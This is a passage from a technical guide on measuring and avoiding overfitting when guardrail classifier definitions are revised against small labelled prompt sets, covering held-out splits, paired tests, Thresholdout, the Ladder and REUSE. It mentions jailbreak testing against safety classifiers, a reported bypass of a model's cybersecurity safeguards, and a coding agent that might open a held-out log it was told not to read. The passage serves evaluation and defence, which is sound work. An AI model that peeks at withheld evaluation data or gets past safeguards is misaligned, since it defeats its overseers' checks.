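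With summaries of up to 128 tokens, the fresh agents fell short of the original validation score by more than 5% at all 38 overfitted checkpoints. They also fell short by that much at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, which gives the test a false-alarm rate of 9%.

Such a clear result is less surprising given that the overfitted models had trained on the validation examples, which the fresh agents did not have. Milder overfitting could pass the test. If an agent had tried 50 learning rates and chosen the one that happened to suit the validation set, the summary would state that learning rate, and a fresh agent using it would reproduce the lucky score.

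### A guarantee based on the length of the description

A short description is likely to overfit only a little. The number of possible short texts is limited, so a short text can contain only a limited amount of information about the evaluation set.

For a single classifier chosen in advance and tested on *n* random examples, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its measured accuracy is off by more than *ε*:

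chance of a larger error ≤ 2 exp(−2*nε*²)

If someone will choose among *M* classifiers after seeing the results, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than *ε* is at most *M* times as large. Setting this chance equal to a small number *δ* and solving for *ε* gives a margin that covers all *M* at once:

*ε* = √(ln(2*M*/*δ*) / (2*n*))

The choice can depend on the results in any way, because the margin already covers every option. A text of at most *B* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* tokens can take at most *V*^(*B*+1) forms. With this number as *M*, the bound becomes:

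|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≤ √(((*B* + 1) ln *V* + ln(2/*δ*)) / (2*n*))

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, it covers only the model that the fresh agent builds from the summary. The formula applies more directly to a guardrail definition, because the definition is the text and a fixed classifier uses it to produce verdicts.

The table shows the bound for guardrail definitions, with *δ* at 0.05 and a vocabulary of 100,000 words. Sixty tokens is roughly 250 characters, the most that AIRS allows for a topic description.

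| What the editor can choose from | Margin with 80 prompts | Prompts needed for a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| One definition, fixed in advance | 15 points | 185 |
| 20 definitions, all written in advance | 20 points | 335 |
| Any text of up to 6 tokens | 73 points | About 4,200 |
| Any text of up to 60 tokens | 210 points | About 35,000 |

Accuracy can't be off by more than 100 points, so a margin of 210 points guarantees nothing. Coverage would need even more data, because the bound would have to hold for TPR and TNR separately. That would take about 35,000 violations and 35,000 harmless prompts, all sampled at random from the traffic the guardrail will receive.

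The bound covers the worst case, in which an editor picks the luckiest of all possible 60-token texts, most of which are gibberish, so it is not a prediction that the error will be this large. It is loose even for the original experiments. With a 32-token summary, the same vocabulary and 5,000 validation examples, the margin is about 20 points, far more than the differences that Bertran and colleagues observed.

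Bertran and colleagues suggest a refinement that gives likely texts a smaller penalty by replacing (*B* + 1) ln *V* with −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that a language model assigns to the text without having seen the evaluation data. If each token of a 60-token definition had a probability of 1 in 20, the number of prompts needed for a 10-point margin would drop from about 35,000 to about 9,200. Eighty prompts would still be too few for any guarantee. They leave open how to choose suitable probabilities.

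### Why benchmark reuse often does little harm

Studies of reused test sets had produced reassuring results long before language models started to write prompts. Bertran and colleagues summarize two from 2019. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had been reusing for years (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*). Models scored noticeably lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues studied more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, where entrants could repeatedly check their scores on a public leaderboard (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*). They compared those scores with the final rankings, which used separate data, and found little substantial overfitting.

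In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed experiments in which programs had tuned the settings of machine-learning models. They found that overfitting to the validation data was common but usually mild. But in some cases, the tuned settings performed worse on new data than the defaults or the first settings tried.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why reusing a test set often does little harm. Successful methods may be simple enough to describe in a few words, as in the experiments with short summaries. Mania and colleagues (2019) point out that competing models tend to make the same predictions, so trying many of them is less likely to produce a high score by chance than the number of attempts would suggest. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) show that having more categories can also help, because someone trying to exploit a test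 set learns less from each score when there are a thousand categories than when there are two.

Guardrail definitions have only some of these advantages. Successive versions of a definition usually agree on most prompts, which limits the effect of lucky choices. But a guardrail typically has only two verdicts, so it lacks the protection that many categories provide. Evaluation files of 50 to 100 prompts are also much smaller than the image benchmarks, which had thousands of test examples.

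### Short definitions and small files

Whether a definition is long enough to overfit depends on the size of its evaluation file. A 60-token definition has room for a general description of financial fraud and about eight short phrases such as "filing false warranty claims". That is enough to fix all eight mistakes in an 80-prompt file one by one, which produced the 10-point optimism gap in the earlier example. On a 5,000-prompt file, eight such fixes would raise accuracy by only 0.16 points.

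The reassuring result from score-only agents may therefore not apply to guardrails. Those agents could not name individual validation examples, and naming eight would hardly have helped when there were thousands. The editor in the AIRS loop reads every misclassified prompt in a small file and can add phrases aimed at each one. In this respect, the loop resembles the hearsay runs and the agents with access to the validation examples. The loop does not retrain the classifier, which was those agents' most damaging option, but pasting a prompt into the definition as an example comes close.

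The hearsay runs are therefore the best available indication of how large the problem is, with gaps of 14 and 18 points on 25 validation cases. A larger file should reduce the gap. A definition of 400 to 600 tokens, the length OpenAI recommends for its reasoning classifier, could increase the gap because it has room for many more special cases.

A team could adapt the reproduction test by asking a fresh agent to rewrite a long definition from a summary of one or two sentences, then comparing the scores of both versions on the tuning set. If the short version scores as well, the extra text probably didn't cause the gain, and the team can use the shorter one. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the lost text may have been patches for single prompts or may have recorded real decisions. For example, no agent could guess from a short summary that a bank wants to allow its employees'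 questions about money-laundering controls but block the same questions from anonymous visitors.

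## Detecting overfitting with held-out data

Rewriting a long definition from a short summary may reveal clauses added to fix single prompts, but it can't measure how much the tuning score overstates the definition's coverage. That requires labelled prompts the editor has never seen.

### Splitting the prompts before the first draft

A team should set these prompts aside before anyone writes the first definition, since an editor who has read a prompt cannot forget it on request. The full procedure is:

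1. Label the prompts, then put near-duplicates and prompts from the same template into one group.
2. Assign whole groups at random to the tuning set, the held-out set or the sealed test set. Each set needs enough violations and enough harmless prompts.
3. Write and revise the definition using the tuning set only.
4. Freeze the definition, the classifier's version and settings, and the scoring program.
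5. Score the first and the final definition on the sealed test set, once.

Step 5 includes the first definition because a final coverage of 0.92 on new prompts is no improvement if the first definition also scored 0.92.

Grouping prompts by template before splitting them prevents a subtler mistake, testing a rule on near-copies of the prompts it was written for. Suppose 80 prompts come from 20 templates with four variants each, such as requests to forge a check, a payslip, an invoice and a receipt. If the team splits the prompts randomly into two halves of 40, about 18 of the 20 templates will have variants in both. A rule written for forged payslips may then catch the forged invoice in the other half. The team would count this as success on a new input, although real users may phrase their requests in ways that match none of the templates.

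Training data from outside sources also needs to be checked for test examples. In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) let AI agents improve models that predict molecular properties, partly by finding more training data. A filter rejected files that came from the same sources as the benchmark. These files contained 64% to 89% of the test molecules.

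The agents never saw the test labels. After the search, the researchers froze the best configuration for each type of change, retrained it and scored it once on the test set. On 22 drug-related tasks, the best changes to the model had improved validation results by an average of 4.1% over the baseline, but they improved test results by only 0.3%. On another four tasks, changes to the model improved test results by 4.2%, while added data improved validation results by 2.2% but worsened test results by 1.9%. The difference between validation and test results varied, so a team can't replace the test by reducing every validation gain by the same proportion.

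### Logging held-out scores out of the editor's sight

A held-out score taken only at the end shows how well the final definition works, but not when the gains stopped. To find that point, the team needs a held-out score for every revision, and the editor must not see any of these scores.

The simplest approach is to save every version, including the rejected ones, and score them all on the held-out set after the editing has ended. If the classifier is a hosted service, the vendor may update the underlying model during the weeks of editing. Scoring all versions on the same day makes it less likely that such an update will be mistaken for the effect of a revision.

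If the team wants to follow progress during the loop, a separate program can score each version and write the results to a log. Telling a coding agent not to look at this log is poor protection if the agent can open it. Running the AIRS scoring command on the held-out file in the agent's session would also show the agent every error. The held-out file, the log and the scoring program should be stored under an account that the agent cannot use.

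The log should contain the text of each version, its TPR and TNR on both sets, and its verdict on every prompt, which is needed to compare versions properly. A team that uses the log to choose which version to deploy should report the figure from the sealed set.

### Comparing two definitions on the same prompts

A paired test uses only the prompts on which two definitions disagree, because the others carry no information about which is better. The numbers in this example are invented:

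| | New definition right | New definition wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old definition right | 370 | 29 |
| Old definition wrong | 15 | 26 |

The old definition classified 399 of the 440 prompts correctly and the new one 385, a drop of 3.2 percentage points. The two disagreed on 44 prompts. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the expected split would be 22 to 22. With *b* for the prompts that only the old definition got right, *c* for those that only the new one got right, and *n* for all prompts:

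difference in accuracy = (*c* − *b*) / *n*

standard error ≈ √(*b* + *c*) / *n*

The standard error is √44/440, or 1.5 points, so the drop is about 2.1 standard errors. McNemar's test, the usual test for this comparison, squares that ratio, which gives (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = 14²/44 = 4.5. If the definitions were equally good, values above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time.

The same reasoning gives the number of prompts a team needs. If two definitions disagree on a share *d* of prompts and differ in accuracy by *Δ*, the difference equals two standard errors when:

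*n* = 4(*d* − *Δ*²) / *Δ*²

With *d* at 0.10 and *Δ* at 0.03, this is 4 × 0.0991/0.0009, or about 440 prompts.

| Drop in accuracy | Prompts needed if they disagree on 4% | Prompts needed if they disagree on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | About 175 | About 440 |
| 2 points | About 400 | About 1,000 |
| 1 point | About 1,600 | About 4,000 |

Small edits that change few verdicts are easier to judge than complete rewrites when both definitions are scored on the same held-out prompts. Scoring each definition on a separate set would take far more data. With accuracies near 90%, each set would need about 800 prompts for a 3-point drop to equal two standard errors.

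These numbers are minimums, because when the true drop equals two standard errors, the measured drop will be smaller than that about half the time by chance. Detecting the drop 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many prompts.

On an 80-prompt file, two definitions that disagree on 10% of prompts differ on only eight. Even a seven-to-one split would arise by chance 7% of the time between equally good definitions. Only an eight-to-zero split would pass the usual 5% threshold, so a new definition would have to score 10 points lower before the test could detect the drop.

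### Enough violations and enough harmless prompts

A team that tracks coverage needs these sample sizes for TPR and TNR separately. To detect a 3-point drop in either rate at 10% disagreement, it needs about 440 violations and about 440 harmless prompts.

A random sample of traffic rarely provides that balance. If 2% of the messages to a bank's chatbot are violations, 440 random messages contain about nine of them, and each one the classifier misses lowers the measured TPR by about 11 points. The team could measure TNR fairly well, but its TPR estimate would depend mostly on which violations happened to be sampled.

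Most teams will have to add violations to the held-out data by writing them or searching old logs. This does not distort TPR and TNR, as long as the added violations resemble those users send. But overall accuracy will reflect the proportion of violations in the held-out data, which differs from the proportion in traffic.

### PolicyGuard's two held-out scores

*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) is the closest published example of the whole procedure. It describes a guardrail that checks what employees type into AI coding assistants and blocks passwords, personal data, confidential business information and attempts to manipulate the classifier. The guardrail uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard model, which applies a 106-line policy defining what to block.

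They generated 2,000 synthetic prompts, mostly in English and Korean. Two annotators labelled them, and adjudication settled disagreements. Prompts from the same family of templates, which differed only in names or values, always went into the same set:

| Set | Prompts | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 421 | Writing the first policy |
| Validation | 435 | Finding errors and revising |
| Hidden holdout | 217 | Checking the frozen policy |
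| Frozen test | 927 | Final evaluation, once |

Park and colleagues used the validation set for tuning and kept the frozen test set sealed. Revision took about 15 minutes over three editing sessions and added ten lines. Seven were rules for blocking text with Korean confidentiality markers, test credentials in a real format, and sensitive content presented as "just for testing". The other three were examples. They planned to stop when the true positive rate had improved by less than 1% in two successive iterations. If each session was one iteration, only the first can have improved the rate by 1% or more.

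They then froze the policy and recorded its hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. They scored both remaining sets in a single run.

| Set | Accuracy | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden holdout | 100% (217 of 217) | 100% | 100% |
| Frozen test | 96.8% (897 of 927) | 96.5% (355 of 368) | 97.0% (542 of 559) |

Coverage on the sealed set was 0.965. The set was large, so the estimate is fairly precise. The 95% Wilson interval is 94.1% to 97.9% for TPR and 95.2% to 98.1% for TNR.

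Park and colleagues describe the perfect score on the hidden holdout as strong evidence against overfitting. The sealed score makes this hard to accept. The policy got 30 of 927 sealed prompts wrong, or 3.2%. At that rate, 217 prompts should contain about seven errors. If the prompts were independent, the chance of none would be:

(1 − 30/927)²¹⁷ ≈ 0.0008

This calculation treats the 3.2% as exact. If we also allow for chance in the sealed set, the probability that all 30 errors would fall in the larger set is still only about 0.0017. The mix of prompts does not explain the difference. Violations make up 40% of the sealed set and 57% of the other three sets combined, but the policy's error rate was similar for violations and harmless prompts.

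One possible explanation is that the hidden holdout was easier. Seven of the errors on the sealed set were on harmless questions about procedures, such as how to rotate API keys (the passwords that programs use). If all such questions came from one or two template families, those families could have landed in the sealed set, leaving no such questions in the holdout.

The prompts may also not be independent, since variants of one template tend to succeed or fail together. If the 217 prompts came from 22 families, and each family was either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance of a perfect score would be about 48%. Splitting by family keeps the sets separate but does not make the prompts within a set independent. A team calculating its sample size should therefore count families as well as prompts.

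A perfect score on an easy set is weak evidence about overfitting, because the first draft might have scored 100% too. The final run compared the finished policy with other formats and models but not with the first draft, so it doesn't measure how much the three sessions improved the policy on new prompts. Overfitting was probably mild, because the editors added only ten lines, mostly general rules, and worked from 435 prompts.

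The revisions may also have caused some of the errors on the sealed prompts. Of the 17 prompts wrongly blocked, five contained realistic but clearly labelled test data, and three contained Korean words that sound like confidentiality markers. Both types are close to the subjects of new rules. The first draft was not scored on the same prompts, which would have shown whether those rules caused the errors.

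Park and colleagues used a paired test to compare their prose policy with the same content in JSON, a structured data format. Accuracy was 96.8% for prose and 90.7% for JSON, and McNemar's statistic was 31.6, far above the threshold. But the separate error rates show a much smaller difference in total errors. The JSON version missed about 27 violations, compared with 13 for prose, and wrongly blocked about seven harmless prompts, compared with 17. That makes 34 errors for JSON and 30 for prose, although an accuracy of 90.7% implies 86 for JSON. The accuracy figure may also count as errors the harmless prompts that the model sent for human review. Prose caught more violations and JSON blocked fewer harmless prompts, so separate paired tests for TPR and TNR would have been more informative.

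The results would also look different in real use. If 1% of prompts contained sensitive data, the policy would correctly block about 96 prompts in every 10,000 and wrongly block about 300. Three out of four blocks would be mistakes, despite an accuracy of about 97%.

### New prompts from a familiar source

All of PolicyGuard's prompts were synthetic, because companies do not release logs that contain their secrets. Park and colleagues acknowledge that real prompts may differ. A sealed set from the same source cannot show whether they do, just as new three-object questions did not show that TextGrad's prompts were weak on seven-object questions.

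Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this blind spot for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. These classifiers were small statistical models rather than written definitions, and were trained on the internal activity of a language model. The data consisted of 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets of attacks and ordinary requests.

Fomin tested the classifiers both on held-out prompts from datasets that also supplied training data and on whole datasets left out of training one at a time. Fomin measured AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.997 on the held-out prompts and 0.912 on the left-out datasets, so the share of malicious and harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.3% to 8.8%.

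The two tests covered different collections of datasets, but the gap also appeared within individual datasets. On six datasets with official test sets, accuracy was 1 to 25 points lower when the classifier had not trained on that dataset.

Many of the datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate model could identify the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. This shortcut can't be the whole explanation, since the 25-point loss occurred on a dataset in which half the prompts were malicious.

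A written definition has fewer ways to pick up such shortcuts than a trained model does, but an editor can still write them in. Suppose a bank's security staff write all the violations in a file and all the harmless prompts come from customer emails. The editor may add a rule that matches the staff's formal style. To prevent this, the team can collect both kinds of prompt from every source and put one source entirely in the sealed set.

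A score on a sealed test set also applies only to the model that produced it. When other models applied the same PolicyGuard policy to the same 927 prompts, the true positive rate fell from 96.5% to 89.7% with Ministral 8B, 86.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64.1% with Llama 3.1 8B.

Even real traffic can change after the team has collected its test data. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested this with language models that rate chatbot replies for bias, toxicity and unsuitable personalisation. A model rated a stream of 500 replies from online shops. At intervals, an optimizer rewrote the rating prompt using human scores for the replies seen so far. After reply 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high- and low-scoring replies.

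The table compares one method's median rating error, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the error of the original prompt. The method rewrites only the scoring rubric, and the results are for one type of stream.

| Part of the stream | Average error | Compared with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the change | 0.37 | 58% lower |
| Just after the change | 0.66 | 12% higher |
| After the next optimization | 0.69 | 11% lower |
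| After the last optimization | 0.52 | 25% lower |

The score before the change was already a held-out score, since the optimizer had not yet seen those replies. It accurately measured performance on that kind of traffic but was a poor predictor of performance on the next kind. All 12 combinations of model and method lost part of their advantage right after the change, and all were again better than the original prompt by the end. Kleinkop and colleagues say that the drop is consistent with the prompt having become too specialised, but that their experiment does not prove overfitting.

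### Attackers who adapt

People trying to get past a guardrail change their approach when it blocks them, but a sealed set contains only attacks that somebody had thought of before the split.

Anthropic has tried to narrow this gap by making its held-out attacks as unfamiliar as possible. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrails based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden types of content. A language model uses the list to generate training examples for the classifier. The constitution is therefore a definition that affects the classifier only through its training data, so each revision requires retraining.

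For one test, the researchers built 5,681 jailbreaks (attempts to get around the guardrail) using techniques absent from the training data. With the classifiers, the model refused over 95% of these held-out attempts, compared with 14% without them. The researchers had chosen the cut-off scores that caught the most attempts in their jailbreak collection. If that collection included the held-out attempts, the 95% may be slightly too high, but any overfitting should be small because they tuned only two cut-offs on thousands of cases.

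*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) splits its data by tester. The test set had about 7,000 exchanges, all from testers whose work never appeared in the training data. This stops a classifier from scoring well just because it has learned particular testers' habits. Guardrail teams could split their own data the same way.

Both sets are still fixed, so they can't show how people respond to a guardrail. To measure that, the researchers also paid testers to look for ways around the live system and counted the serious bypasses they found. These counts can be too small to rank good systems. In Cunningham and colleagues' study, testers found five serious bypasses of one system in 569,000 attempts and one of its successor in 198,000. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one serious bypass about half the time.

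In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic gives no figure for that increase. A test set made only of variants of the reported technique would have shown the improvement but not the additional false positives.

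### When the policy's meaning has changed

The labels in a sealed set record what people wanted the guardrail to do when they labelled the examples. People often revise that judgement as they read more examples. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*.

In one study, nine practitioners used a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's answers. The model's task was to extract names of people, organisations and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants graded answers as good or bad, and the tool looked for checks that matched their grades.

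Some participants added criteria when they came across a new type of bad answer, and others reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by rejecting any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how many answers failed this test, they wanted to accept answers in which most of the entities were proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Some went back to change earlier grades, while another kept giving bad grades to answers that seemed fine, to stay consistent.

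A guardrail's held-out labels can also become outdated when its policy changes. Suppose a bank's sealed set has 400 prompts labeled harmless, and 12 of them ask exactly how a scam works. The bank later decides to block such questions. A revised definition that follows the new policy perfectly will have a TNR of at most 97% on the old labels, and a paired test will count the 12 prompts as regressions. The team has to relabel all its sets under the new policy before it compares definitions.

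Relabelling can raise the score without any change to the classifier. The two participants relaxed their rule after seeing what the model usually did, and labellers who can see the guardrail's verdicts may similarly move the policy toward those verdicts. Labellers should therefore work without seeing them.

Later researchers have asked how much of this drift reflects better judgement. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that both people and language models refined and added criteria after seeing answers. It raises the possibility that both were reacting to peculiarities of those answers, in which case the criteria would be overfitted. A team could check by asking a second group of labellers to apply the old and new wording to prompts that neither group had seen.

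*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) offers a way to measure drift in raters' judgment. People rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves, before and after researchers tuned the system to their criteria. Both waves included the same control idea. If a person rated the control idea one point higher in the second wave, the researchers subtracted one point from that person's ratings of the new AI ideas. Without this correction, the researchers could mistake more generous ratings for an improvement in the system.

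A guardrail team can do the same by mixing some previously labelled prompts into each new batch. If labellers now block 10% of the old prompts they used to allow, the policy has changed in practice, even if nobody has edited its text.

### Checking a revised classifier on live traffic

The first prototype of Anthropic's classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested was so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary users' traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. An improved version for the same areas of risk refused about 1.74%.

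For a separate classifier that covered chemical weapons, the researchers set the cut-off scores on public datasets and then measured refusals on 5,000 random conversations from the site. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Because these conversations were not used to set the cut-offs, they provided an independent check on them.

Cunningham and colleagues later compared four systems and ran the final one for a month in shadow mode, meaning that it classified real traffic but its outputs did not affect users.

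| System | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% |
| Final version | 0.050% |

The researchers had adjusted the first two systems to each refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On live traffic, one refused almost twice as many as the other, a difference that the public data could not have revealed.

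The final system refused about 0.05% of live traffic. This is an upper limit on the share it wrongly refused, because some of the refused requests really do break the policy. At about 500 refusals per million requests, there are also few enough cases for people to review.

Misses are much harder to find this way. If one conversation in 10,000 breaks the policy and the guardrail catches 95% of those, it misses one conversation in 200,000. A reviewer who reads 5,000 random conversations that the guardrail let through would probably find no misses. Live traffic can therefore replace the harmless half of a test set more easily than the half with violations.

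Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes a revision that started from the classifier's written rules, or constitution. Claude Fable 5 had launched with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Staff spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. They consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In testing, the number of biology questions passed to the other model fell by about 85% across the company's products. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the same figure for medical and biology questions and adds that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

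Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use biology, but it published no miss rate. An 85% fall in interventions could come from a definition that separates harmless questions from dangerous ones more accurately, but some of it could also come from missing more dangerous questions. Running the old and new classifiers on the same harmful prompts and comparing the results with a paired test would show whether the new one misses more.

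## Using the same held-out data more than once

A team that doesn't look at any held-out scores until editing ends may discover that its last ten revisions achieved nothing. Most teams would rather check progress along the way and act on it, but then the held-out set guides the revisions and becomes a second tuning set. *AgentEvolver* (2026), a paper on AI agents that revise their own systems, states, "Feedback used for another revision becomes development evidence."

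### How checking results leads to overfitting

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the problem on data that contained nothing to learn. The researchers generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random yes-or-no label, and split them into a training half and a held-out half. A simulated analyst looked for measurements that correlated with the label on the training half, then checked each one on the held-out half. It kept those whose correlations had the same sign on both halves and were at least one standard error from zero on each. It then predicted the label by a vote among 500 of these measurements.

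The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both halves and 50% on fresh data. About one measurement in 20 passes both checks by luck, which leaves about 500. Their correlation with the held-out labels averages about 0.015, but together their votes shift the total by about a third of a standard deviation, enough to raise accuracy from 50% to 63%.

The analyst learned only whether each measurement "held up", without studying any held-out case. A team learns the same kind of thing when it confirms each wording change on the held-out set. A guardrail team makes perhaps 20 such checks instead of 10,000, but its held-out set is also much smaller.

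An AI editor can do the same if it can see the scores. In *ReForge* (2026), a language model revises the rules that a video service uses to choose picture quality. The model sees the acceptance scores of its earlier attempts, so it can tune later attempts to them. The paper therefore uses separate recordings to judge whether a revision works on the network as a whole.

### Why teams cannot simply use new data each time

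A fresh held-out set for every revision would solve the problem, but 20 revisions would need 17,600 labelled prompts, because detecting a 3-point drop in either TPR or TNR took about 440 violations and 440 harmless prompts in the earlier example. If 2% of traffic breaks the policy, finding the 8,800 violations would mean searching about 440,000 messages.

Other fields have the same difficulty. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), several of them from the US Food and Drug Administration, point out in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* that collecting a new test set for each change is often impractical, especially when changes are minor or frequent.

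The alternative is to reuse one set and reveal less about it. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) describes a system that answers each test with only "pass" or "fail". After 20 tests, there are 2²⁰ possible sequences of answers, or about a million, but the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of this number. The table applies the earlier formula for choosing among many classifiers, with a margin of 10 points and 95% confidence.

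| How a team tests 20 definitions | Labelled prompts needed |
|---|---|
| One set, all definitions written in advance | About 335 |
| One set, "pass" or "fail" after each definition | About 880 |
| A new set for each definition | About 6,700 |
| One set, exact accuracy after each definition | About 9,300 |

The last row is a worst case, because real editors do not exploit every digit of a score. In that case, a team that reports exact scores needs more data than one that replaces the held-out set each time.

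### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a program, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst can study the training data freely, which for a guardrail would be the tuning set. For each new definition, the program follows these steps:

1. It calculates the definition's score on the tuning set and on the held-out set.
2. It compares the difference between them with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding a little random noise.
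3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the tuning score. The editor learns only that the two scores are close.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the held-out score with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

For example, if a definition scores 95% on the tuning set and 94% on the held-out set, the program will usually return 95%. If the next version scores 97% and 89%, it will usually return a figure near 89%.

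Without the noise, an editor could learn about a single prompt by making an edit that affects only that prompt and checking whether the answer changed. Noise hides the influence of any single prompt, a property known as differential privacy. Because the editor can't detect that influence, they can't fit the definition to individual prompts.

In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. When 20 of the measurements carried a real signal, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier. The held-out half had 10,000 cases. Dwork and colleagues used less noise than their proof requires.

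For 20 definitions, a budget of one, a margin of 10 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.1 million held-out prompts. The practical settings don't suit small files either. With 80 prompts in each set, the two scores of a definition with a true accuracy of 90% would differ by more than 4 points about 40% of the time by chance, and each such difference could use up part of the budget.

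### The Ladder

Competition websites have a similar problem, because entrants submit many versions and watch their position on a public leaderboard. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that changes only when a submission is clearly better. It works as follows:

1. The program stores the best score so far.
2. It scores each new submission on the held-out data.
3. If the new score beats the stored one by more than a set step, it publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that step.
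4. Otherwise it publishes the old best score again.

On Blum and Hardt's Ladder leaderboard, an entrant whose submission falls short of the required improvement can't tell whether it was slightly better than their previous best, slightly worse or much worse. In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so 2,000 submissions cause ten times the error of 20. For the same increase in submissions, Blum and Hardt's upper limit on the Ladder's error rises by a factor of only about 1.4.

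"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" tests its proposed leaderboard, the Ladder, with a simple attack. The attacker submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 400 submissions and 4,000 labels, the combined answer would score about 57% on those labels and 50% on any others. The ordinary leaderboard greatly overstated such an answer's accuracy, while the Ladder stayed within the error expected from chance. The Ladder gives a new score only when a submission beats the best one so far, which random submissions rarely do, so the attacker has little to combine. For the same reason, twenty equally good definitions produce only 2.6 apparent improvements on average.

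Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, where it produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard. It did little harm there, but the test could not show much benefit because the competition had little overfitting to prevent.

A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so a second version sets it at one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Suppose two guardrail definitions disagree on 8 of 80 held-out prompts. The new one must be right on at least six of those eight, which an equally good definition would do by luck 14% of the time. This rule blocks the smallest chance gains but lets many others through. Blum and Hardt call their use of the significance test heuristic because it does not correct for repeated testing.

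### One bit per revision

Bertran and colleagues reduced the feedback further, to a single bit indicating whether a new model beats the best one so far. Their version requires no minimum improvement. In their comparison on eight tasks, agents did no worse without seeing the scores.

The guarantee comes from counting. Suppose the team allows *T* queries. The first model always counts as an improvement, so by the *j*th improvement, the editor can have seen at most *N* different histories:

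*N* = (*T* − 1 choose *j* − 1)

This is the number of ways to place the other *j* − 1 improvements among the remaining *T* − 1 queries. With *n* examples and an error probability of *δ* for this improvement, the measured accuracy is within the following margin of the true accuracy:

margin = √(ln(2*N*/*δ*) / (2*n*))

Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 queries and seven improvements, with an overall error probability of 5% divided equally among the seven. At the first improvement there is only one possible history. At the seventh there are about 14 million. The formula gives these margins:

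| Held-out examples | First improvement | Seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 1,000 | 5.3 points | 10.5 points |
| 200 | 11.9 points | 23.5 points |
| 80 | 18.8 points | 37.2 points |

A team with 5,000 held-out examples can make 50 adaptive queries and still have a useful estimate. With 200 examples, a measured accuracy of 95% at the seventh improvement would guarantee only that the true accuracy is above 71%. Measuring coverage with margins about this wide would take 200 violations and 200 harmless prompts.

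A tighter formula is available when accuracy is high. Bertran and colleagues applied it to five classification tasks and got margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points. The actual differences between validation and holdout scores were at most 1.9 points. For a guardrail that scores 95% on 200 prompts, the formula would raise the guaranteed accuracy at the seventh improvement from 71% to about 78%.

The guarantee fails if the editor has another source of information about the held-out data. For example, if the editor is a language model and the held-out data comes from a public collection of jailbreak prompts, the model may have been trained on that collection. Private prompts avoid this problem as long as nobody pastes them into the editing session.

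### REUSE

A Ladder limits the error in a score, but a single-bit reply can still approve a change that makes the system worse. REUSE, which Sun and colleagues developed to counter their three sources of false improvement, is stricter. With a probability of at least 95%, every change it accepts during the whole run is a real improvement.

Each round has the following steps:

1. The editor writes one or more candidates, using a separate development set and the earlier accept-or-reject decisions.
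2. REUSE runs each candidate and the current system on the same evaluation examples.
3. It compares the two with a paired sign test, an exact relative of McNemar's test. The test gives the probability that a fair coin would favour the candidate at least this strongly on the examples where the two disagree.
4. It accepts a candidate only if that probability is below a limit for the round. If several qualify, it takes the one with the largest gain.
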